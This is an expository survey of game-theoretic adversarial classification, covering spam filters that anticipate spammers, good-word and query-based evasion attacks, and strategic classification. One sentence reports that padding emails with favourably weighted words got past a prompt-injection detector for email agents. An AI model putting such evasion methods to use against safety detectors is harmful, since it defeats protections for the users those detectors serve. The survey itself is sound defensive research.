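- **Added words.** The spammer could add words but not remove any, at a cost of 1 per word. The idea was that the sales pitch was fixed and everything else was padding.
- **Added length.** The spammer again only added words, but paid 0.1 per character, as if paying for each bit of mail sent.
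- **Synonyms.** The spammer could replace a word with one of its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, for 1 per replacement.

The paper gives the limits as 20 words or 200 characters. (Strictly, the spammer would stop one short, since a disguise that costs the whole gain earns nothing.)

The table below gives the paper's counts of both kinds of error on Ling-Spam at each of the three penalties for blocking legitimate mail. Each cell shows the number of spams missed, out of 481, and then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

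| Filter and type of mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, untouched spam | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, added length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, added length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
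| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

Padding the spam with well-chosen words got all 481 messages past naive Bayes. The filter still blocked two real messages, so its owner would have been slightly better off without it. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 spams under the same attack, one fewer than naive Bayes missed when the spam was unaltered.

Synonyms were less useful to the spammer, presumably because many words have no innocent-looking substitute. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes still caught 73 spams after the spammer had made every worthwhile change. But the adversary-aware filter also recovered less, and missed 164 spams. The paper doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that a word has few synonyms, so each altered message has few possible originals, and the sum in equation 10 raises its score by less.

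The paper's main measure was average utility per message, with a maximum of 1. From the counts above, the adversary-aware filter scored 0.94 against added words at a penalty of 10, and naive Bayes scored 0.66. At a penalty of 1,000, the scores were 0.89 and 0.32. About three fifths of that 0.57 gap comes from one legitimate email that naive Bayes blocked and the other filter passed. The rest comes from the 317 spams that only the adversary-aware filter caught. The results at the highest penalty are therefore fragile, although the filter's advantage in catching disguised spam clearly rests on more than one or two messages.

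On Email-Data, where more than half the mail was spam, the disguises pushed the utility of naive Bayes below zero, but the adversary-aware filter still caught a large share of the spam in every scenario. To imitate ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data. The results were only marginally worse. For that test they left out the overall proportion of spam, which differs greatly between the two collections.

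### A filter tested against its own assumptions

The spammer in these tests was the program that the filter's equations describe, with the same costs and gain. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, pointed out that filtering becomes trivial if the filter's owner knows exactly how spammers alter their messages, because the owner can then recover the originals. Something close to this seems to have happened in the tests with added words and added length, where the number of spams the filter missed was within one of the number naive Bayes missed on unaltered spam.

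The tests therefore show that the calculation works when its inputs are right, but not how much protection remains when a spammer's gain or costs differ from what the filter assumes, or when the spammer chooses badly. Dalvi and colleagues named imprecise knowledge and suboptimal attackers among the problems for future work.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, later tested this kind of mismatch on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, with a spammer who could add at most one word. When the attacker's beliefs about being caught differed greatly from what the filter's owner had assumed, a filter that assumed exact knowledge of the attacker was less accurate than one that allowed for uncertainty. The two filters did about equally well when the attacker behaved nearly as assumed.

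The costs in the 2004 tests were also invented. Nobody had measured what an extra word costs a spammer, or whether a delivered message is worth 20 times as much. The figure of 20 matters because it let the spammer add enough words to disguise every message that naive Bayes would have caught in the added-words scenario. A spammer who has to guess which words will help needs many more. Jorgensen and colleagues describe experiments by Lowd and Meek in which words picked at random from a dictionary made spam more likely to be blocked, and the best method of guessing needed about 150 words to get an average spam through. Those experiments used other filters and other mail, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but at a cost of 1 per word, a spammer who gained 20 from a delivered message wouldn't have added 150 words.

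The 2004 tests did not cover the cost of measuring each feature, which the general model also assigns to the filter's owner. This cost matters in a field like counter-terrorism, where a measurement may take staff and expensive equipment, but it is almost zero for checking whether an email contains a word.

These results come from tests of word-counting filters on spam from the early 2000s, so they are little guide to how well a present-day mail provider would do. The trick of adding good words has stayed relevant longer than the filters it was meant to beat. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that random padding did not help attackers get past a linear detector of malicious emails, but that repeating the words with the most favourable weights, such as "please" and "minutes", did.

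### Spam that arrives undisguised

In the 2004 tests, the spammer disguised every spam message that naive Bayes would otherwise catch and that was worth disguising. Equation 10 shows how the adversary-aware filter treats such a message if it arrives undisguised.

In its original form, the example message contains "free" but not "meeting" and is 3.0 over the threshold. The first term of equation 10 sums over the other messages that an optimal spammer would turn into this one. There are none, because the standard filter blocks this message and the spammer only turns messages into ones that filter passes. The second term is I(x') · P(x' | spam). The cheapest disguise costs 2.5, less than the gain of 4, so the spammer would have disguised the message, and I(x') is 0. Both terms are therefore 0, and P_A(x' | spam) = 0.

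According to the calculation, then, the message cannot be spam, so S is zero and only L remains in the two utilities. At every penalty used in the tests, blocking has a negative utility and passing a positive one. The filter therefore passes the message, although naive Bayes would have given it odds of twenty to one, above its threshold.

Oddly, raising the estimate of the spammer's gain makes the filter more lenient towards plain spam. If the owner thinks the gain is 2, a disguise that costs 2.5 isn't worthwhile, so I(x') is 1 and the filter blocks the same message.

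For a spammer with a gain of 4, the outcomes for this one message are as follows.

| | Standard filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer sends the disguised version | Passed, spammer nets 1.5 | Blocked, spammer loses 2.5 |
| Spammer sends the original | Blocked, spammer nets 0 | Passed, spammer nets 4 |

A spammer who learns that the owner has installed the adversary-aware filter does best by leaving the message unchanged. The owner would then prefer the standard filter, so at least one side would want to switch in every cell.

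On Ling-Spam, at a penalty of 10, naive Bayes caught 387 of the untouched spams and none of the same spams with added words, so the spammer must have been able to disguise all 387 at a profit. By equation 10, the adversary-aware filter would pass all 387 if they arrived undisguised. It would then miss at least four fifths of the spam, while naive Bayes missed about one fifth. The 2004 tests neither confirm nor contradict this derivation, because the published tables and charts include naive Bayes on untouched spam but not the adversary-aware filter.

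Dalvi and colleagues noted that the spammer's manipulations can also reduce false positives, because spammers are unlikely to send a spam unaltered and so the filter passes many legitimate messages that naive Bayes had blocked. The filter lets raw spam through for the same reason, since it can't distinguish raw spam from a legitimate message with the same features. On Ling-Spam, this removed two false positives at the lowest penalty and one at each of the others.

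Naveiro and colleagues also found fewer false positives with their own filter, and they gave the same explanation in more detail: the filter puts very little weight on the possibility that a suspicious-looking message is unaltered spam. Their main experiment ran the filter only on attacked mail, so it too left out the unfavourable case of unattacked mail. Other researchers have remarked in passing that if the attacker changes nothing, the 2004 adversary-aware classifier gets some inputs wrong that the original classifier got right.

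How serious this is depends on how many spammers behave optimally, and people facing a classifier often don't. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) examined models in which everyone responds perfectly to a known threshold, citing the 2004 game as an example. They proved that such models leave an empty region on the losing side of the threshold, because everyone close enough to cross it has done so. Real data often have no such gap. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 was smooth around 620, a common cutoff for better loans. In a field experiment in Kenya, people could earn a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Even those who had seen the app's exact weights responded very noisily, though mostly in the right direction. Spammers may be more practised than these people, but the adversary-aware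 filter relies on the region being completely empty.

The filter could avoid most of this damage by assuming that a small share q of spammers never disguise their messages. The original message would then have P_A(x' | spam) = q · P(x' | spam) instead of zero, and its score would fall by log(1/q). It started 3.0 over the threshold, so the filter would still block it as long as q is above e⁻³, or about 5%. A message that started further over the threshold would need a smaller q. However, the filter would also go back to blocking some of the legitimate mail it had started letting through. Naveiro and colleagues' method could include this assumption because it replaces the ones and zeros in equation 9 with estimated probabilities.

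A cruder approach avoids the problem without modelling the spammer. Jorgensen and colleagues describe how Webb and others tested four filters, whose accuracy was as high as 98% on normal mail but fell to between 50% and 75% when spammers mixed in passages of legitimate text. Training on half normal and half camouflaged messages, with all the camouflaged ones labelled as spam, improved accuracy on the camouflaged mail. The training set still contains ordinary spam, so it gives the filter no basis for treating undisguised spam as impossible.

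### The repeated game and its oscillation

So far each side has moved once since the standard filter was installed. Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue on Ling-Spam, in the added-words scenario. At the end of each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on that round's mail, labelled with the filter's actual decisions, and designs the next disguises to beat this model. The owner uses the same model as the starting point for the next adversary-aware filter. This is a simplification, because the spammer doesn't work out a perfect answer to the adversary-aware filter and therefore never discovers that plain spam gets through.

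They justified the simplification by checking that the retrained naive Bayes model performed about as well as the adversary-aware filter it imitated. The check also suggests that plain retraining does nearly as well as that filter once disguised spam has arrived and been labelled. The adversary-aware filter's main advantage is that it can block the first wave of a new disguise, before anyone has examples of it.

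In every round, the adversary-aware filter did much better than the naive Bayes model the spammer had set out to beat, and the difference was largest at the penalty of 1,000. But the players never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values from round to round.

The cause is the weight of the good words. Suppose "meeting" occurs in 33% of legitimate mail and 10% of spam. Its presence contributes log(0.10/0.33) = −1.19 to a message's score, which makes it an attractive word to add. The spammer adds it widely, and 82% of the next round's spam contains it. In a model trained on that round, the contribution is log(0.82/0.33) = +0.91, so the word now counts as evidence of spam. The spammer drops it and pads with other words. The following round's spam has "meeting" in only 10% of messages again, the next model returns the weight to −1.19, and the spammer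 goes back to it. (The paper says at this step that the neglected words get a high log-odds. The argument needs a low one.)

Graham's advice to keep retraining leads to this when the disguise consists of ordinary words. The full swing depends on each model learning from the latest round alone. If the owner pooled two rounds of spam, "meeting" would appear in 46% of it and contribute +0.33, so the spammer would have to find a third set of words instead of returning to the first. The 2004 experiment can't show whether the game would then settle or just take longer to repeat.

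Jagadeesan and colleagues found a related cycle in a model that uses a single score instead of words. A decision-maker, such as a lender, accepts everyone above a threshold, observes how people respond, and picks the best threshold for the new data. If everyone responds perfectly, there is a threshold that retraining doesn't change, but there is none if any fraction of people, however small, never respond.

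The empty region is again the cause. When the threshold is high, no strategic applicants remain just below it. The people who do remain there haven't changed anything, and the lender judges them more accurately by lowering the threshold. Strategic applicants who could not reach the old threshold then move up to the new one, and the lender raises it again. Retraining swings between these two thresholds indefinitely. In a simulation with 100,000 people, the swings were already substantial when almost everyone responded perfectly.

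## Who moves first and what each side knows

A spammer who knows which filter the owner has installed can get the example message past it, by disguising it for the standard filter or sending it plain to the adversary-aware one. An owner who knows which version is coming can block it. The result depends on who chooses first and what the other side can find out before responding. A spammer with a gain of 4 and the same price for every word can net 4 from this message or lose 2.5 on it, depending only on what each side knows.

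### Choosing at the same time, and choosing first

If each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The example has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one in which both sides randomize.

Suppose the owner can install only the standard filter or the adversary-aware one, and scores +1 for a blocked spam and −1 for a delivered one. (A filter that blocked both versions of the message would also block more legitimate mail, which this small game leaves out.) Let s be the chance that the standard filter is running. The disguised and plain versions are equally good for the spammer when

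1.5s − 2.5(1 − s) = 4(1 − s)

which gives s = 0.8125. The owner, in turn, has no reason to prefer either filter if the spammer disguises exactly half the messages. At this equilibrium half the spam gets through, and the spammer nets 0.75 per message on average.

If the owner chooses first and the spammer sees the choice, they are playing a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies to it. Committing to either filter alone lets all the spam through, because the spammer always sends the version that filter passes. But the owner can instead commit to a random draw for each message that selects the standard filter slightly less than 81.25% of the time. Plain spam is then slightly better for the spammer, so the spammer sends only plain spam, and the owner blocks about 81% of it. Moving first helps this owner a great deal, as long as the spammer learns only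 the odds and not the result of each draw.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a similar matching problem in image classifiers. An attacker who can't examine or query the target model can design the attack against a surrogate, a substitute model trained on similar data, and hope it also works on the target. The target's owner chooses between an ordinary model and one hardened against such attacks, and the attacker makes the same choice for the surrogate.

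Across nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better on average when the surrogate model they built attacks on matched the owner's model, with both hardened or both ordinary. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, attacks built on ordinary surrogates cut the accuracy of ordinary targets by 49.2 percentage points more than attacks built on the best hardened surrogate. Against hardened targets, hardened surrogates did better, but by as little as 4.6 points. Fenaux and colleagues concluded that merely disclosing whether a model is defended can sometimes weaken it. Their attacker may change an image freely within a fixed distance, so modification costs do not affect the result.

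Dalvi and colleagues expected equilibria of the general game to be intractable, probably because there are so many possible strategies. A filter assigns one of two labels to every possible message. Three yes-or-no features allow 8 messages and so 256 filters, while 500 features allow 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ filters, and an equilibrium strategy may randomize among any of them. Naveiro and colleagues add that the equilibrium also requires each side to know the other's payoffs, which opponents in security have reason to hide.

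### An equilibrium that can be computed

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, solve a game in which a defender faces an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user, whose behaviour follows a known distribution. The attacker picks a behaviour and receives its reward whether or not they are caught, but loses a fixed amount c_d if they are. The defender gains whatever the attacker loses, minus c_fa for each false alarm. The attacker and defender choose simultaneously.

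They proved that the defender loses nothing by considering only filters that flag every behaviour whose reward to the attacker reaches some threshold. With N possible behaviours, that leaves N + 1 filters instead of 2^N. In most cases the defender has to choose the threshold at random, since an attacker who could predict it would stay just below it.

The equilibrium follows from two balances. The attacker will use several behaviours only if they are equally profitable, so each extra unit of reward must raise the chance of being caught by 1/c_d. The defender will flag a behaviour some of the time, but not always, only if the attacks caught are worth exactly as much as the false alarms cost. That requires

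attacker's frequency = [(1 − p)/p] · (c_fa/c_d) · ordinary users' frequency

for each such behaviour. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only over the most rewarding part of their range.

In one of their examples, the attacker can hit a target up to 100 times for a reward of 1 each, and ordinary users access it 20 times on average. One user in five is an attacker, the attacker's penalty for being caught (c_d) is 120, and the defender's penalty for a false alarm (c_fa) is 140. Under their formulas, the defender never flags anyone with 23 accesses or fewer, flags 24 accesses with probability 1/120, and adds another 1/120 for each further access. The attacker therefore nets 23 on average from any number of hits between 23 and 100. Even an attacker who hits the target all 100 times escapes about 36% of the time, because ordinary users almost never do this and so the attacker rarely does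 either.

Dritsoula and colleagues' game is nearly zero-sum, so linear programming can easily find its equilibrium. Spam doesn't have this structure, and they said their model cannot describe spam filtering, where a blocked message earns the sender nothing. They thought it suited fake news and malicious apps, which make money before anyone takes them down.

### Finding a way past an unknown filter

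The spammer in the 2004 model could read the filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives the attacker much less: one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, a cost function, and the ability to submit any message and see whether it passes. A spammer could do this by opening an account with the mail provider and sending it test messages. The attacker has to find a message that passes at the minimum cost, or at most some fixed multiple of it, but doesn't have to learn the whole filter. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

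The cost is a weighted distance from the message the spammer would most like to send, with a price per unit for each feature. If features can take any value and the filter is linear, the best attack changes just one of them. Suppose one feature lowers the score by 3 per unit at a cost of 2, another lowers it by 2 per unit at a cost of 1, and the score has to fall by 6. Using the first alone takes 2 units and costs 4. Using the second alone takes 3 units and costs 3. Any mixture costs something in between, so the attacker should put everything into the feature with the largest effect for its price. (The 2004 pruning rule assumed that the spammer could repeat the best change indefinitely, and here that is actually true.)

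To find a feature that affects the verdict, the attacker changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature changed must have some weight. The attacker repeatedly halves the range of that feature's values to locate the value where the verdict flips, then moves to a point a known distance from the boundary. From that point, the attacker changes each of the other features separately until the verdict flips. A feature that needs a change of half a unit has twice the weight of one that needs a whole unit. Each search is short because every halving doubles the precision.

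Yes-or-no features have no intermediate values, so the attacker can't search them by halving. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can change such a filter's verdict is NP-complete, but they found a fast method for when every change costs the same. The attacker starts with the passing message and lists its differences from the ideal spam. The attacker then drops any difference that isn't needed, replaces any two with a single new one if the result still passes, and repeats until neither step works. The final message costs at most twice the minimum.

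The factor of two comes from a short argument. Suppose the score must fall by 3.0 and the shortest disguise makes two changes, so one of them must remove at least 1.5. Suppose also that the attacker has found a disguise with five other changes, none of which can be dropped. Any four of them must then remove less than 3.0 in total, so if those four are divided into two pairs, one pair must remove less than 1.5. The attacker can replace that pair with the single change that removes at least 1.5, and the message still passes with four changes instead of five. The same reasoning applies to any disguise more than twice as long as the shortest, and the full proof also covers disguises that share some changes.

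Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, both linear methods. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could change words from a dictionary list of 23,000, from the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or from 1,000 random ones. They ran each combination of filter and word list 1,000 times and counted each added or obscured word as a cost of 1.

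| Filter and word list | Median cost | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
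| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The typical disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than a fully informed spammer would have made, and none needed more than 50% more. These figures exclude 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by starting from a different pair of messages.

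If queries are free, the 2004 assumption that the spammer knows the filter exaggerates the danger only a little. Without this knowledge, the spammer would wrongly give up only on messages where the gain falls between the true minimum cost and a slightly higher one. The size of the gain matters more. At a cost of 1 per word, a spammer with the 2004 gain of 20 would abandon at least half of these messages against the naive Bayes filter but disguise at least half against the other filter.

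But the model assigns no cost to queries, even though each one is an email that someone has to send. If a query cost a hundredth as much as changing a word, 261,000 of them would cost 2,610, over a hundred times the cost of the 23-word disguise they lead to. A spammer with a gain of 40 nets 17 from each delivered copy of that disguise, and would recover the cost of the search after 154 copies. A bulk mailer could easily send that many if the filter stayed the same for long enough. If the provider allowed only 1,000 test messages a day, the search would take 261 days, and the provider would presumably have retrained the filter by then. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter is any use against later versions of it.

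They did not design their algorithm to use few queries, and they reported that domain knowledge can reduce the number significantly. The counts in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how many queries a skilled spammer would need.

### Putting odds on the spammer

The owner has a harder problem, because nobody can query a spammer's costs and gain. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't assume that the owner knows them. Instead, the owner gives each one a probability distribution, then repeatedly draws a set of values at random and works out the spammer's best attack for those values. The owner estimates the probability of a particular attack as the share of draws in which it is the best one.

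Naveiro and colleagues applied this to the 2004 game, putting these estimates in place of the ones and zeros in the adversary-aware filter's sum:

P_A(x' | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) · P(spammer turns x into x')

In the running example, the cheapest disguise costs 2.5. Suppose the owner thinks the spammer's gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 4. The spammer disguises the message only if the gain exceeds 2.5, which has probability 0.75, so the spammer sends the original undisguised with probability 0.25. This lowers the original message's score by log 4, or about 1.4, from 3.0 above the threshold to 1.6 above it. The 2004 filter used a fixed gain of 4, so it assigned the undisguised message zero probability of being spam.

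The result for the disguised version hardly changes. The total falls from 110 to 87.5 because its most common original now counts for 67.5 instead of 90, and the message is 4.0 over the threshold instead of 4.2. The uncertain owner therefore blocks both versions, but legitimate mail that resembles plain spam is again at risk of being blocked.

Naveiro and colleagues used 1,000 draws per estimate in their main experiment. They put the cost of adding a word between 0.4 and 0.6 and the gain from a delivered spam message very close to 5. When they let the spammer add up to two words to messages from Spambase, their filter classified 90.4% of mail correctly, compared with 72.4% for naive Bayes. It missed 18.7% of the spam, compared with 60.1% for naive Bayes.

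These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. In the main experiment, the simulated spammer's real cost and gain were exactly in the middle of the narrow distributions the owner had assumed. The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest quantity to guess, and having to guess it brings back the regress that the 2004 assumptions prevented. Naveiro and colleagues stop the regress by centring the spammer's belief on the owner's own estimate of the probability that a message is spam.

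Their first method also needed a filter that models how often each message occurs, as naive Bayes does. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, extended the idea to classifiers that output only a label or its probability. The owner simulates original inputs and attacks on them, keeps the originals whose attacked versions match the received input, and averages the classifier's outputs for those originals. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so the method then accepts near matches.

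Gallego and colleagues illustrated the need for this with a program that classified software as harmless or as one of three kinds of malware. Its accuracy fell from 69% to 53% when an attacker could change one of its 76 yes-or-no features, and to 42% when the attacker could change four.

### A filter that anticipates replies to itself

Whether its model of the spammer is certain or uncertain, a filter can still have the weakness that the spammer is replying to some other filter. The 2004 owner predicted how spammers would evade naive Bayes and then installed something else. Li and Vorobeychik had the owner choose a filter by its performance after spammers have replied to that same filter. This is Stackelberg play with the owner as leader. If w stands for the filter's weights and O(w, x) for the version of spam x that the spammer sends in reply to them, the owner picks w to minimize

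Σ loss(w, x) over legitimate mail + Σ loss(w, O(w, x)) over spam

plus a penalty on large weights. This removes the odd blind spot for plain spam. If the filter passed a message undisguised, the spammer's best reply would be to send it that way, and the loss would appear in the second sum.

Li and Vorobeychik worked with yes-or-no features and two models of the attacker. The first attacker looks for the lowest-cost version of the message that passes the filter, sends it if the cost is within a budget, and otherwise sends the original. This is almost exactly the 2004 spammer, with the budget in place of the gain. The second attacker also cares how innocent the message looks. In the form they solve, this attacker minimizes the message's score plus the cost of the changes, and goes back to the original if the result would still be blocked.

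On the example message, such an attacker makes every change that removes more log-odds than it costs. It adds "meeting", which removes 1.5 at a cost of 1, and replaces "free", which removes 2.0 at a cost of 1.5. It doesn't add "regards", which would remove only 0.9 at a cost of 1. The 2004 spammer makes the same changes, but if "regards" cost 0.8, this attacker would add it too and end up further below the threshold.

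The owner's problem is hard because spammers would respond differently to each candidate filter. Li and Vorobeychik wrote it as one large integer program. To keep the program manageable, they grouped the spam into 100 clusters with one representative attacker each, and added a possible attack only when it turned out to matter. Even so, the program could handle only dozens of features.

Their second method can handle thousands. It trains a filter, computes the best evasion of that filter for each spam, adds these messages to the training set as spam, and trains again until no new evasions appear. In their experiments this took 5 to 20 rounds. When it stops, the training set already contains the best evasions of the final filter, so the training loss is at least as large as the lowest loss the owner could achieve against these attackers. This guarantee depends on finding the spammer's best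 evasion each time, which is often NP-hard. It doesn't cover a real spammer who finds a better evasion than the owner's program did.

On spam and handwritten digits, the exact method clearly beat standard classifiers and two earlier game-based ones when attackers had limited budgets, and retraining did nearly as well. Li and Vorobeychik also report that retraining remained effective when the real attacker differed from the modelled one in several ways.

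A tie between attacks can matter in this kind of game. If two disguises suit the spammer equally well, the owner may prefer to face one of them. Pessimistic bilevel optimization assumes that the spammer always picks the tied option that is worse for the owner. "Bilevel" means that one optimization problem, the spammer's, sits inside another, the owner's:

minimize over w the maximum of F(w, X), where X is any of the spammer's best replies to w

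F is the filter's total loss and X is the set of messages the spammer has altered.

In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) noticed that an attacker with no restrictions tends to produce gibberish. They took a spam message saying that the reader's account had been compromised and used BERT, a language model, to represent it as a list of numbers. A reworded warning got past their classifier, but a string of random letters looked even less like spam to it, so an unrestricted attacker would send the letters. They therefore required each altered message to stay similar to the original, as measured by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way. The reworded warning scored 0.992 and the gibberish 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 rules out only the gibberish.

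They trained on the earliest 2,000 messages in a collection of 68,338 emails and tested on later mail year by year, then did the same with Amazon reviews, some of them fake. Training against either a restricted or an unrestricted attacker beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year. The restriction improved the best scores only slightly, but results varied far less across 100 random starting points, so the owner needs fewer training runs to get a good filter.

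The size of the improvement is less impressive. In their main comparison, Benfield and colleagues report results for the best setting in each test year, which a filter's owner could not have known in advance. When they fixed the settings and varied one at a time, the median scores differed from ordinary logistic regression's by at most about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The later emails had also changed for reasons unrelated to filters, so the test can't distinguish resistance to evasion from resistance to ordinary drift.

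An earlier method by Brückner and Scheffer penalizes the attacker for distance instead of setting a limit on it. It did worse than the restricted method in every year of the email test except 2006, and struggled to beat ordinary logistic regression on the reviews. These results aren't good evidence that limits describe spammers better than penalties do, because the older method also measures distance differently, as a straight line instead of an angle. Benfield and colleagues suggest this difference as the reason for its poor results on the reviews.

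### When the people gaming the rule are not attackers

The gain-minus-cost model also applies to people who are not attackers. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models an institution that publishes a rule for accepting applicants, who then alter their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the alteration costs. This is a Stackelberg game with the same order of play as Li and Vorobeychik's. In the paper's example, children from homes with many books do well at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would buy books that nobody reads.

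The alteration may be a lie, a harmless waste of money or a real improvement. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) describes two identical houses, one 1 km from a railway station and valued at £500,000, the other 4 km away and worth considerably less. The owner of the second house might understate the distance to get a higher valuation without changing the house. An owner who paid for repairs instead might get a higher valuation and deserve it. In the 2004 game, by contrast, spam remains spam whatever the spammer does to it, so the filter's owner never has a reason to encourage changes.

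The other difference is that deserving people respond too. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a true credit score of at least 620. Applicants can raise their scores at a cost of 1 per 10 points, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay, and a loan is worth 3 to them. They will pay for up to 30 extra points, so with the threshold at 620, the lender accepts people whose true scores are as low as 590. Moving the threshold to 650 fixes this, because only people with true scores of 620 or more find it worthwhile to reach it. But an applicant with a true score of 630 now has to spend 2 to get a loan the lender wanted to give them anyway.

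Legitimate senders in the spam game never alter their mail to get past a stricter filter, so the filter blocks more of what they send.

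## What a cost function can and cannot express

Every prediction about the spammer so far depends on the modification cost W, whose value was assigned in each example or experiment. Researchers have used W to represent at least four different things: money or labour, sales lost because the altered message persuades fewer people, technical impossibility, and distance from the message the spammer would ideally send. The same edit can have a low W in one of these senses and a very high W in another.

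### Four meanings of cost

Dalvi and colleagues combined three kinds of cost in their tests. The price per character represented money, the restriction to synonyms protected the spammer's sales, and the ban on removing words in two of the scenarios was equivalent to an infinite cost.

Suppose a message contains the word "free" and a link to a shop, and comes from an internet domain that the spammer registered last week. Delivered unchanged, it would earn $100. The filter has a yes-or-no feature for each word, one for the link, and one for whether the domain is at least a year old. The spammer wants to send the message tonight. With invented figures, four possible changes compare like this:

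| Change | Money and labour | Lost sales | Technical cost | Distance (features changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | $0.20 | $1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace "free" with "complimentary" | $0.20 | $10 | 0 | 2 |
| Delete the link | $0.20 | $100 | 0 | 1 |
| Make the domain a year old | $10 | $0 | ∞ | 1 |

If W measures labour, deleting the link scores the same as adding "meeting", even though recipients can't buy anything without the link. The two edits also score the same if W measures distance, and replacing "free" then looks like the worst choice. Letting the domain age costs only a renewal fee and loses no sales, but the spammer can't do it by tonight.

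A real spammer faces the first three kinds of cost together, so a sensible W would add the money to the lost sales and be infinite for impossible changes. Distance can be added to that sum only once each unit has a price, because the spammer compares W with a gain in dollars. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) makes a similar point about bank fraud. It is hard to say whether switching a transaction's device from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small or a large change, but it certainly costs the fraudster something.

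The effect of a cost also depends on whether the spammer bears it when the message is blocked. Labour is spent either way, but a less persuasive message loses sales only if it arrives. The 2004 formula subtracts W whether or not the message arrives, which suits labour. The distinction doesn't matter for a spammer who knows the filter and so never uses a disguise that fails. But suppose the gain is 4, the disguise costs 2.5 and the chance of delivery is 60%. If the cost is labour, the spammer expects 0.6 × 4 − 2.5 = −0.1 and gives up. If it is lost sales, the spammer expects 0.6 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.9 and goes ahead.

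The small game between two filters changes too. In the original game, a blocked disguise cost the spammer 2.5, and the owner ran the standard filter 81% of the time at equilibrium. If the 2.5 is only lost sales, a blocked disguise costs the spammer nothing, and the standard filter's share falls to 4/5.5, or about 73%.

Some researchers measure cost in time. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) scored changes to phishing websites by how long they take. A change that the operator can make within a day has a cost of one unit, and a change that takes several weeks has a cost of four. They based this scale on earlier research in which the median phishing campaign lasted under 21 hours.

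Allagan and colleagues assign a cost of 1 or 2 units to changing a page's links or security certificate, and 4 or 8 to improving its domain's age or traffic. In a stricter version of their table, the attacker cannot make such slow-to-change features fully legitimate. They describe the units as operational friction rather than money, so their attacker has a budget but no gain to compare it with.

### What the 2004 filter needs from its costs

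The adversary-aware filter's shortcuts don't work with every W. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that costs are never negative, that a cost is zero only if nothing changes, and that the triangle inequality holds. They did not assume symmetry, so changing x into x' may cost more or less than changing x' into x. (They called this a semi-metric. Mathematicians more often call it a quasimetric.)

It is sensible not to require a cost function to be symmetric, since a change and its reverse can have different costs. Adding "meeting" to a sales pitch is easy, but removing "free" may lose customers. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that a security feature may be expensive to increase but easy to decrease. In Allagan and colleagues' model, features can only move towards looking legitimate, because moves in the other direction have infinite cost.

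Dalvi and colleagues described the costs in all three of their test scenarios as metrics, which would make them symmetric. That can't be right for the scenarios with added words, where only removal has an infinite cost. The error doesn't affect their proofs, which don't use symmetry.

The assumption that every change has a positive cost fails more often than it might seem. Sahami and colleagues' filter used a message's hour of arrival, which a spammer with a scheduling program can presumably change at no cost. Some edits might even improve sales, which would make their cost negative. A spammer has no reason to avoid unnecessary changes that are free, so the filter can't safely rule out an original message just because turning it into the observed one would involve such changes.

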